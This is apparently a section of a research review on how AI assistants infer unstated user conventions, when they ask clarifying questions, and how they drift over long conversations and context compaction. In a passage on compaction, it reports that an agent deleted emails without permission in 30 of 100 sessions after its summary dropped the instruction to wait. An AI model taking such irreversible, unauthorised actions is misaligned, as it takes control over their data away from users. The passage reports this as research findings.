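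Researchers are still trying to reduce these biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type among the features it tries to correct for.

### What developers leave out of their prompts

Developers also have expectations they don't state. A developer building a travel assistant may write a page of instructions without mentioning that replies should begin with a summary. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet such expectations anyway, what happens when the model changes, and whether stating every expectation helps.

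The researchers chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each, they used GPT-4o to extract requirements from existing prompts, list possible failures and examine the mistakes of smaller models. Three people then marked the requirements they considered important, and the researchers kept 20 per task that at least one person had marked. The 60 requirements covered content, style and format.

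Each prompt stated only 10 of a task's 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement was stated equally often. They checked the outputs with small programs or with a language model, which agreed with human checks 95.6% of the time on average. The models tested were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini.

Models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when it was left unstated, and up to 93.1% less often. Still, in 41.1% of cases they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary or avoiding special characters, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather.

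The models that Yang and colleagues describe as guessing these requirements may just be following their defaults. A prompt for a travel assistant contains little evidence about whether its developer wants a summary at the top, and a model that always writes one will satisfy only the developers who want it. The 41.1% therefore mostly shows how often the models' defaults happened to match a list of widely shared requirements. This would also explain the gap between format and conditional requirements, because a fixed habit can satisfy a rule that always applies but not one that depends on the traveller's destination.

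Performance on a requirement also varied more than twice as much across prompts when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated.

#### How an update can break an expectation

The researchers next compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most updates left behaviour unchanged or improved it, but performance fell in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

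Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the model became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. A developer whose customers relied on skimmable answers would have received fewer such answers without changing the prompt. The change wouldn't have looked like an error, because the new replies followed a different default without breaking any instruction.

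#### Why stating everything doesn't solve it

Writing every requirement into the prompt is only a partial remedy, because models follow each one less reliably when there are many. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, the models met them 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Some requirements conflicted. For example, a rule that made descriptions easier to skim clashed with other formatting rules. But many of the losses had no obvious conflict behind them. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%, apparently because the model missed that instruction among the others. Newer models follow long prompts better, so these percentages are probably out of date, but long prompts still cost more to process and are harder to maintain.

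The alternative is to state only the requirements that the model would otherwise miss. With n requirements, a developer can describe any prompt as a row of n ones and zeros, r, where 1 means that the prompt states the requirement. The aim is to find:

r* = the r that gives the highest average success on all n requirements, stated or not

If each of 20 requirements can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ possible prompts, slightly over a million, which is too many to test. The researchers used a search method that tries a few combinations and uses the results to choose the next. With a budget of nine prompts, it improved Llama 3.3 70B's average success by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41–45%. It dropped 77% of the format requirements, the kind that models most often meet without being told. A second method, which took the requirements into account as it reworded and reordered them,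 improved success by 5.8%.

Developers don't seem to choose well by themselves which requirements to state in a prompt. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts when nobody stated them, so much of what developers had written was redundant for those models. That may change after an update, so Yang and colleagues recommend testing every new model against the full list of requirements, including those the prompt leaves out.

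## Deciding whether to ask or to guess

Sometimes the cues don't show which convention a user follows. A user who opens a conversation with "how hot should the oven be for cheesecake?" gives almost no sign of whether they use Celsius or Fahrenheit. The assistant can guess Celsius and answer "160 °C", with or without saying that it has assumed a Celsius oven. It can also give both temperatures, "160 °C (320 °F)", or ask which scale the oven uses.

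OpenAI tells its models to ask, or to state an assumption, when a mistake would have serious consequences. This instruction doesn't specify how serious the consequences or how likely the mistake must be.

### What a question is worth

In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to calculate the benefit of asking a question. This benefit, called the *value of information*, is how much asking before acting improves the expected outcome. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI assistants.

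The assistant starts with a belief, which is a probability for each convention the user might want. It uses this to work out how well each possible reply would do on average:

expected utility of a reply = Σ over conventions of P(convention) × utility of the reply under that convention

The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best reply. The assistant then imagines each answer the user might give to its question, updates its belief, and finds the best reply again. Averaging over the possible answers gives the value of acting after asking:

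value after asking = Σ over answers of P(answer) × expected utility of the best reply after that answer

value of information = value after asking − value of acting now

If the value of information is greater than the cost of asking, the assistant should ask.

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that a user wants Celsius. The right unit has a utility of 0, the wrong unit has a utility of −1, and asking subtracts 0.3 for time and annoyance. Replying in Celsius without asking has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, compared with −0.9 for Fahrenheit. Asking would ensure the right unit and so gain 0.1 over guessing Celsius, but that is less than the 0.3 it subtracts, so guessing is better.

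Suppose someone asks in English about tax on rental income, and the assistant is 60% sure that they live in England. Advice about the wrong country's rules carries a penalty of 20, because the user may not notice the mistake and may file an incorrect return.

| | Oven temperature | Tax rules |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the likelier convention | 90% | 60% |
| Cost of a wrong guess | 1 | 20 |
| Value of acting now | −0.1 | −8 |
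| Value after asking | 0 | 0 |
| Value of information | 0.1 | 8 |
| Cost of asking | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Net value of asking | −0.2 | 7.7 |

The numbers are invented, but the tax result doesn't depend much on them. When a question settles the matter completely, the assistant should ask if

(1 − belief) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Under these assumptions, the assistant should ask about the oven only if it is less than 70% sure, but about tax whenever it is less than 98.5% sure. But the audit of institutional assumptions found that models often assume one country's public rules without asking.

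A question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still be worth very little. If the assistant asked the imaginary users who wrote "colour" where they live, it would learn a good deal about them, but the answer would change the oven temperature it gives only for the few Americans. On the scale used here, the question would be worth about 0.02.

Some methods choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several models answer the same request, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates how much the models disagree. Strong disagreement suggests that the request needs clarifying, and the best question is the one whose answer reduces the disagreement most. This avoids the expense of human labels, as intended, but it ignores the stakes, so the same level of disagreement counts equally whether the request is about an oven or a tax return.

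### Stating the assumption or covering both readings

An assistant that states its assumption makes a wrong guess less costly. Suppose it begins its tax advice with "In England". Nine out of ten readers who live elsewhere notice, and for them the cost falls from 20 to 1, the nuisance of having to ask again. The expected loss is then:

0.4 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) = 1.16

This is far better than guessing silently, which loses 8, but worse than asking, which loses 0.3. For the oven, naming the unit already states the assumption, so the assistant gets most of the benefit with no extra effort.

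Covering both readings removes the risk of a wrong guess, but makes the reply longer. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, compare this option with guessing and asking by giving each conversation a score:

score = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

Suppose accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, with a penalty of α for each question and β for each word. If asking a question or covering a second reading would raise expected accuracy by δ points, asking is worthwhile when α is less than δ, and covering the second reading with m extra words is worthwhile when β × m is less than δ. A second oven temperature adds about one word, but a second set of quantities for a whole recipe adds many. The penalties also depend on the setting, since a driver may prefer a short question to a long spoken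 answer.

Berant and colleagues gave models these costs as numbers in the prompt. Even strong models didn't adjust their behaviour to the costs, with or without reasoning step by step first. The researchers then had one copy of Gemma 2 9B play the user and another the assistant, and trained the assistant on the conversations that scored best under each combination of costs. The assistant learned to adapt its approach to the costs, including to values it hadn't seen in training.

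In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to list the plausible readings of a question, each with its own answer. They rewarded it for covering all the valid answers when a question was ambiguous and for adding nothing unnecessary when it was clear. On questions about short passages, the trained model covered every valid answer to 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 45.5% for the same model given only instructions to do so. Its answers were also closer to the correct ones than those of an earlier system that asked questions, although the two systems used different underlying models.

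The trained model also listed too many readings. On clear questions about passages, only 40.7% of its answers matched the single correct one. Saparina and Lapata consider extra readings better than a silent mistake where safety is at stake, which is reasonable. Applied to conventions, the same habit would have the model give temperatures in two units in every reply to a user who settled on Celsius an hour ago.

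For some conventions, an assistant can't practically follow both readings, so it has to guess or ask. A Polish letter can't address its reader as both the informal *ty* and the formal *pani*, and a reply in two languages is twice as long.

### When one answer serves a whole conversation

A question about a convention may be worth asking even if the first reply alone wouldn't justify it, because the answer applies to every later reply that uses the convention. The answer to a question about content usually helps with only one reply.

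If the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants Celsius and the user never corrects it, guessing has an expected loss of 0.1 for each reply that contains a temperature. Over ten such replies the expected loss is 1, while the loss from asking once is still 0.3. Asking is better if there will be four or more such replies.

But most people would complain the first time they saw Fahrenheit. If a correction costs the user 0.3, the expected loss from guessing is

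0.1 × (1 + 0.3) = 0.13

however long the conversation lasts, and guessing wins again. If only half of users would correct the mistake and the others would put up with it for all ten replies, the expected loss is

0.1 × (0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 10) = 0.565

and the assistant should ask.

The length of the conversation matters mainly for mistakes that users don't notice or don't like to mention. A cook will notice an oven temperature in the wrong units and say so. A British consultant may not see the American spellings in a long report until a client does. A user addressed too familiarly may be annoyed for an hour without complaining. It is therefore more useful to ask early about spelling and forms of address than about oven temperatures, even though a wrong temperature causes more immediate trouble.

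All this assumes that the assistant keeps following the user's answer. If it drifts after six turns, the user has had to answer a question for only six turns of benefit. Waiting can also help, because the user's next message may contain the cue without the assistant having to ask.

### When people ask

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues tested whether people weigh questions this way in *Act or Clarify?* (2026). In their first experiment, 125 people chose replies in everyday scenes. When a customer asked a bartender "What drinks do you have?", for example, participants could list every drink, only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or they could ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied whether customers were equally likely to want either kind or almost certainly wanted one of them, and whether the menu had two or four drinks of each kind.

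When participants were unsure, they tended to list everything if the menu was short and asked more often if it was long. Giving one oven temperature in both units is like reading out the short menu, and this evidence suggests a considerate person would do it.

The second experiment was about actions. In one scene, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and participants rated how likely they were to open one or to ask which. In other scenes, a mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale when there was any doubt, but were no higher with three cabinets than with two. Higher stakes raised them by only about 4 points.

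Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the menu results with *expected regret*, the amount a person expects to lose by acting now rather than with full information. This equals the value of information for a question that would settle everything. In their model, regret raises the probability of asking gradually:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^−τ(expected regret − c))

Here c is the level of regret at which a person is equally likely to ask or not, and τ sets how sharply the probability of asking changes around that level. The model matched how often people asked about drinks, and did so better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the length of the menu. It was less accurate about which drinks people listed when they didn't ask. The researchers did not vary how burdensome it was to ask, so the experiments can't show how much annoyance people would accept to avoid a mistake.

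In longer exchanges, however, *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked about ambiguous wording, mostly, it seemed, as a deliberate way to save effort. When they did ask, they had often already acted and wanted to check that they had done the right thing. An assistant can do the same by answering "160 °C" and adding "tell me if your oven is in Fahrenheit". A user who wants Celsius can ignore the offer, so it is much less trouble than a question that holds up the reply.

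### How often models ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined logs from two chatbot services and found that users clarified their meaning far more often than the assistants asked about it. The assistants tended instead to write more than the user had reasonably asked for. In a collection of conversations between people, by contrast, the person seeking help and the person giving it clarified at similar rates, 3% and 2%.

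Newer models ask for clarification more often. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored assistants on whether they asked for missing information when a request needed it. The average was 24.2%, and twelve older models scored below 10%, but the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but almost any addition to the request lowered its score, even an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. Developers routinely add such instructions, so a model that asks sensible questions in a test may stop asking them in a product.

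In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the thing each one was about, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for the missing information, or declined to answer, 33.7% of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

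The replies seldom showed that the model was guessing. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained hedges such as "I think" about as often as wrong answers to complete ones. The system prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged both questions and caveats, though stating an assumption usually takes less effort than asking.

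It is harder to measure whether a model asks at the right moments than how often it asks. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models had to place pieces by following ambiguous instructions. They asked more when their stated beliefs about which piece was meant were spread over more pieces, and nearly all their questions named the piece in doubt. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked so rarely that the researchers couldn't tell whether these two models reliably asked about the ambiguous pieces.

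### Making the model do the calculation

Models don't weigh questions well by themselves, so researchers have written software around them that calculates whether to ask. Dong and colleagues have the model estimate the probability of each thing the user might want. The model then predicts the user's answer to each candidate question and re-estimates those probabilities as if the user had given that answer. The software calculates each question's net value and asks the question with the highest, or acts if none is positive.

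They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. In one game the model had to identify an animal, for a reward of 1, and in another a patient's disease, for a reward of 10. The researchers compared their method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and asking until the model's confidence passed a set level. They tried many settings for the fixed number and the confidence level, and used the best ones in the comparison.

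The method did as well as the best alternative or better in 18 of 20 conditions. With the same cost per question, it asked more about diseases than a confidence rule did, because a wrong diagnosis lost more. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing games, for different costs per question:

| Cost of a question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
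| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When asking was penalized most heavily, the best policy was never to ask, and the method did worse. With accurate beliefs, the method should on average do at least as well as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The comparison is otherwise demanding, because a developer would rarely know the best number of questions in advance.

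*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a wrong answer. In its method, REVOIR, the model proposes several things the user might mean and scores each against the conversation. It then simulates two futures, one in which it asks and the user answers, and one in which it acts and the user accepts or corrects the result.

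REVOIR was tested on ambiguous factual questions, with another model playing the user. In one version the conversation ended with the assistant's first answer, and in the other the user could correct it. With Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct it, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. That total rose for every other method. REVOIR is the only one of these methods that follows the approach recommended in the oven example, which is to guess when a correction is easy.

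A second test had an assistant prepare meals for simulated people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of the preferences of people it had no examples of, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions. It also asked about a fifth as many questions. It beat a policy of always asking by about 6 points, but only when its prompt included examples of other people's preferences. Without them, it roughly matched that policy while asking one eleventh as many questions. Knowing what people commonly want evidently let REVOIR ask fewer questions and satisfy more preferences.

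When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer without their method, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* had found that reasoning models were more likely to ask than other models, so the effect of more reasoning may depend on the model and the task. Developers therefore can't rely on a higher reasoning setting to make an assistant ask questions.

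### Training models to ask better questions

Calculating the value of every question takes many extra calls to the model. Training can build some of the judgment about when to ask into the model. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did this with requests for images in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*.

They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs and split each into separate details, such as the colour of a car. They hid between 1 and 15 of the details and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could then question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what it asked. At the end it wrote its own description, which earned this reward:

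reward = hidden details in the final description / all hidden details

The researchers trained the assistant with reinforcement learning. For each request, the assistant held 32 separate conversations. Training made the assistant more likely to repeat what it did in conversations that scored above the average for that request, and less likely to repeat what it did in those that scored below it. A detail that was easy to guess would appear in most of the 32 conversations, so it gave none of them much advantage. The training therefore mainly rewarded useful questions.

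Training taught the assistant to ask better questions but didn't make it better at guessing. When it could ask a patient simulated user one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after.

Seventy-six people then tested the two assistants in 456 sessions. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping when they chose. They answered an average of 2.81 questions with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the other, and the trained assistant's images were closer to the photograph. Its sessions were also shorter, averaging 440 seconds rather than 534.

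The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so the average conversation rose from 195 words to 267. People may have stopped earlier because they felt they had said enough, or because the long questions tired them. The study doesn't separate these explanations, though the better images support the first.

In this study, the participants decided when the assistant stopped asking questions. In simulations where the trained models could choose, they tended to stop too soon, and the share of details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. This is partly because training fixed the number of questions, so the reward did not train them to judge when a question was worth asking. Berant and colleagues trained that decision directly by penalizing each question.

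### From image details to conventions

None of these experiments tested questions about a reply's units, spelling or tone. The same rule for when to ask applies to conventions, but the numbers that go into it differ.

An assistant can often infer a convention from the user's messages or the setting, whereas it can't infer the colour of a car in a photograph it has never seen. It therefore starts with much more confidence about the convention, and asking is less useful. Berant and colleagues treated all the readings of an ambiguous question as equally likely during training. A model that applied that assumption to conventions would ask the cook whether to use Celsius, even though she had already mentioned 180 °C. Training on questions about content may therefore make assistants ask about form too often.

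The image study also rewarded choosing well which of many missing details to ask about. But with conventions, usually only one or two are in doubt, and the wording of the question is obvious. The hard part is deciding whether to ask, and the trained models did less well at that.

The meal-planning test comes closest to testing conventions, because a preference for having drinks first is partly about how to serve a meal and could apply to many meals. Its results suggest that an assistant that knows well what similar users want can skip most of its questions. However, the users were simulated, so they didn't get bored or change their minds.

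Research on conventions offers some evidence about how serious a wrong guess is. The bilingual judges in OLA would seldom have accepted a reply in the wrong language without comment. Replying in the wrong language is therefore a fairly serious mistake, but users are likely to correct it, which again favours guessing when the cues are reasonably clear.

### Where the calculation fails

The calculation depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the person with the tax question lives in England, when the evidence supports only 60%. It will calculate the expected loss from guessing as 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 for asking. It will therefore guess, but the expected loss is really 0.4 × 20 = 8. Dong and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes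 mattered more. Checking a model's confidence is therefore more urgent for tax or employment questions than for recipes.

Nobody knows precisely how bad each outcome would be, either. Berant and colleagues supply numbers for this and suggest that developers could estimate them from users' feedback. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that there is no obvious common scale for a long-winded answer, which wastes time, and a broken door, which may be irreversible. For many conventions, a rough estimate is enough. In the example above, the assistant should ask about tax if a mistake is rated at 5 and also if it is rated at 50. But whether it should ask about British or American spelling in a report depends on who will read the report.

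The total penalty for asking also rises with the number of questions. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. An assistant that asked separately about language, units, spelling, form of address and layout would incur a penalty of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If each question annoyed the user by 0.3 more than the one before, the total would be 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 4.5. People also differ in how much they mind being asked, and an assistant with a memory could record that. Asking only which country the user lives in and inferring everything else would fail for the cook, whose conventions don't all come from one country.

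*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious drawback of asking questions, found in an experiment with 180 people. Participants used an assistant to plan tasks such as a trip or the purchase of a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of every three plans broke a requirement that was visible on the screen, such as installation within a week.

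People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading the plan (55 seconds on average, compared with 81 in the other group) and accepted more of the faulty plans unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). Part of the difference may be because the questions made the plans fit people's preferences better. But people were also less likely to point out a mistake when it concerned something the assistant had asked about (23%) than when it did not (37%), which a better fit doesn't easily explain.

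If this carries over to conventions, someone who has just told the assistant they live in Ireland may check its tax advice less carefully. Asking would still be worthwhile in the example, but the assistant should then name the country again in its answer so the user can see which rules it applied.

Sometimes an assistant has to guess a convention in order to ask about it. If it doesn't know which language a user prefers, it still has to choose one to ask in. To ask in Polish whether a user prefers the informal *ty* or the formal *pani*, it has to use one of them or word the question awkwardly to avoid both. In these cases, a cautious guess is often better than a question. If the assistant begins politely, the user can invite it to be less formal, as people do with each other.

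Sometimes an assistant has nobody to ask. If it summarises invoices overnight, it may have no user until the morning, and another program may be the only reader of its output. Asking then means stopping work, which is far more disruptive than asking a user who is present. The assistant should still stop if a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, such as a payment in the wrong currency. Otherwise it should write dates and amounts in the form that is hardest to misread, and record its assumptions where the first person to open the file will see them.

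## Keeping a convention through a long conversation

An assistant infers the user's conventions again from the transcript for every reply. The cook's remark about 180 °C can affect the reply at turn 9 only because it is still in the transcript. Unless someone writes down "this user wants Celsius", the convention exists only as a pattern in the messages.

A small risk of error at each reply adds up. If the model has a 98% chance of using the right unit each time, and one reply doesn't affect the next, the chance of 20 correct replies in a row is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

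### Why a pattern is easier to lose than an instruction

A summary can repeat an explicit instruction like "Use Celsius, please," and a program can find it. The only evidence that the cook prefers British spelling is one "colour" at turn 1, and nothing marks that word as important. If the pasted American recipe contains "color" four times, a model that doesn't separate pasted text from the user's own writing may treat the recipe as stronger evidence and use American spelling.

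Users also renew some conventions more often than others. Each message in English is new evidence that the reply should be in English. The cook gives new evidence for Celsius only when she mentions a temperature, which she may never do again after turn 2. An assistant will therefore probably keep replying in the right language, but it may more easily switch units or spelling.

Most experiments on drift have tested explicit instructions, stated facts or assigned personas, so they probably understate the risk that an assistant will drift from an unstated convention.

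### What pulls a model away from a convention

#### Distance from the start

A model can quickly stop following even a plain instruction. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to begin all its replies with the letter "o". The first reply begins with "ok", but the next two ignore the rule. The paper attributes such failures to three processes that reinforce each other. Early errors carry over into later turns, the model's long replies outweigh the user's instructions, and the model's focus shifts from standing instructions to the current topic.

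*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was *attention*, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. As the conversation grows, the opening instructions may receive a smaller share of that weight. Models have changed a great deal since then, and many can now process far longer transcripts.

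Some newer models still have trouble keeping conventions in long conversations. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on transcripts about 100,000 tokens long. The first message contained one of 15 standing instructions, such as to use metric measurements, and the model had to choose between a reply that followed the instruction and one that broke it. In transcripts of an agent using tools, it chose the reply that followed the instruction 65.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% when there was no instruction. In transcripts assembled from many ordinary chats, the figures were 59.2% and 51.2%, so the instruction had little effect.

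When the researchers shortened the transcript and put the instruction right before the question, the model chose correctly at least 93% of the time. The model could therefore follow the instructions, but this comparison changed both the length of the transcript and the position of the instruction.

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, December 2025) found no decay in a test that gave models 12 facts and rules, then put 400 to 800 words of distracting text in every user message. GPT-4o still had all 12 right when the researchers stopped at turn 142, and a DeepSeek model had all 12 right after 200 turns.

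But every message also asked for a summary or an answer that depended on those facts, and GPT-4o often repeated them word for word, so the last copy was usually only one turn back. Conventions that appear in every reply, such as the language, get similar reinforcement, but a unit of measurement that comes up twice in fifty turns does not.

#### Recent text in another style

Pasted documents and search results can change even the language of a reply. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on questions with background passages in various languages. On one set of questions that called for answers in Chinese, the model's language consistency was 0.981 with Chinese passages, 0.930 with Arabic, 0.903 with Russian and 0.883 with English. When the answer should have been in English, consistency was at least 0.998 whatever the language of the passages.

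*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents in English and five Asian languages, and its results are consistent with this. When the conversation was in English and only the tool descriptions were in another language, the agents nearly always used the expected language. Their performance varied more when the customer spoke one of the Asian languages and the tools, policies and database stayed in English.

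Both results are about language, but the cook's recipe could affect units and spelling in the same way.

#### The model's own last slip

The transcript includes the assistant's earlier replies, so the assistant can take one of its own mistakes as a pattern to follow. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a similar problem with the content of answers. They split instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

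The 15 models scored about 90% on average when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. The study's main result is an average drop of 39% across the six tasks. Performance fell even in conversations of two turns. The models' best attempts became only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew much larger. They tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early, and then rely on that answer when later information should have changed it.

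These tasks tested missing information, not conventions, and the models are now old. But the same reliance on earlier replies could turn one slip into a habit. Suppose an assistant switches to Fahrenheit after 2% of its correct replies. In the long run:

share of wrong replies = slip rate / (slip rate + recovery rate)

If the assistant returns to Celsius after half of its wrong replies, about 3.8% of its replies will be wrong. If it copies its own mistakes and returns to Celsius after only 5% of its wrong replies, the share rises to 28.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why correcting a mistake promptly also improves later replies.

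A product may also switch models during a conversation, so that the new model continues from replies it didn't write. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found measurable changes in performance even when the switch came at the last turn. The size of the change depended largely on how strongly the first model's replies influenced other models and how easily the second model was influenced. The second model may pick up habits from the earlier replies, such as their length and formatting.

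#### A return to defaults

When assistants drift from a convention, they often drift toward their defaults. Leins and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues in which models gradually forgot users' constraints and returned to their usual way of responding. An assistant that loses track of British spelling, for example, will probably return to American spelling, its default.

This is why drift affects some users more than others. An American who likes bulleted lists may never notice it, because the defaults already suit them. The cook is affected more because several of her conventions differ from the defaults. For the same reason, a test can detect this kind of drift only if the convention differs from the model's default.

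### When software cuts or summarises the transcript

The causes above can operate even when the whole conversation is still in the model's context. When a transcript becomes too long to fit, software may remove the cue for the convention.

One approach is to keep the latest messages and any earlier ones that seem relevant to the current question. Hong and colleagues point out that this can discard standing instructions, because a rule to start replies with "o" has nothing to do with the question's topic. Cues to unstated conventions are even more likely to be lost, since a search for messages relevant to a question about invoices is unlikely to return one about the colour of a cheesecake.

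Agents more often use *compaction*, in which a language model summarises the session and the agent continues from the summary. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents do this. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

#### How much a summary loses

On average, the shortened transcripts that Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of the standing instructions. That average includes two simpler methods that kept almost none, and individual results ranged from 0% to 98%. Transcripts made from ordinary chats were the hardest, and no method kept more than 28.3% of their instructions with the standard summarising prompts. Preferences, such as for metric units, were among the best-preserved types of instruction, but even the best open model kept only 36%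 of them.

Wang and colleagues also asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. It deleted none before compaction, but afterwards it deleted some without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller losses in real use. Users had stated 269 constraints across 44 coding sessions, and the next summary preserved 81% of them. With a second model as the judge, the measured loss was 24.5% instead of 19%. The two studies' results may differ partly because real constraints usually concern the current work, while Wang and colleagues added theirs to unrelated conversations.

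In the coding sessions, summaries dropped 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover the requirements from its own files, while the instructions may exist only in the conversation. The same would apply to conventions. An agent can reread a half-finished report on disk to see which spelling it uses, but no file records that the user likes short, informal replies.

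Repeated summaries made the losses worse. In a separate test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules, such as not using the internet. The prompt explicitly asked the models to keep constraints and preferences, but on average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a rule that has been dropped is not restored. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.51 rules, and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.73.

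#### Why unstated conventions may fare worse

These experiments measured only what users had stated. Salle and colleagues told the model that extracted the constraints to leave out inferred preferences. A summariser may be less likely to preserve a convention that appears only in how the user writes than one the user has stated.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) notes that a summary restates the session in another voice, which can change what seems settled or important. The summary "The user is baking a Polish cheesecake and needs an oven temperature" describes the cook's task accurately but omits "colour", "twaróg", 180 °C and her lower-case fragments, which were the evidence for how to answer her.

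A simple precaution is to keep the user's own messages word for word and condense only the assistant's replies and tool output. Hong and colleagues built their system, Rhea, partly on this principle. Pasted documents would need separate treatment, because a long recipe, for example, takes up space and may contain the wrong conventions.

The summariser's instructions can protect some conventions too. Salle and colleagues' prompt tells the model to write in the user's language, and a developer could add a line about units and spelling. The developer should also tell the agent that it is working from a summary and where to find the original. As *Wait...what was I doing?* points out, an agent that doesn't know what is missing has little reason to look for it.

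### Whether drift keeps growing

Drift could get steadily worse as a conversation goes on, or it could level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible next tokens with those from a reference model, GPT-4.1, that knew the original goal:

D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

Here q(y) is the tested model's probability for token y and p(y) is the reference model's. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and grows as they move apart. The researchers then estimated how D changes from one turn to the next:

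change in D = a + b × D + random variation

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below. The expected change is zero at −a/b, which the paper treats as the level where drift settles.

In one experiment, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone. Over eight turns, the user increasingly pushed for a conversational style and personal anecdotes. In some runs, the researchers restated the original rules partway through.

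| Model | a | b | Estimated level | Level with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.74 | −0.96 | 1.81 | 0.59 |
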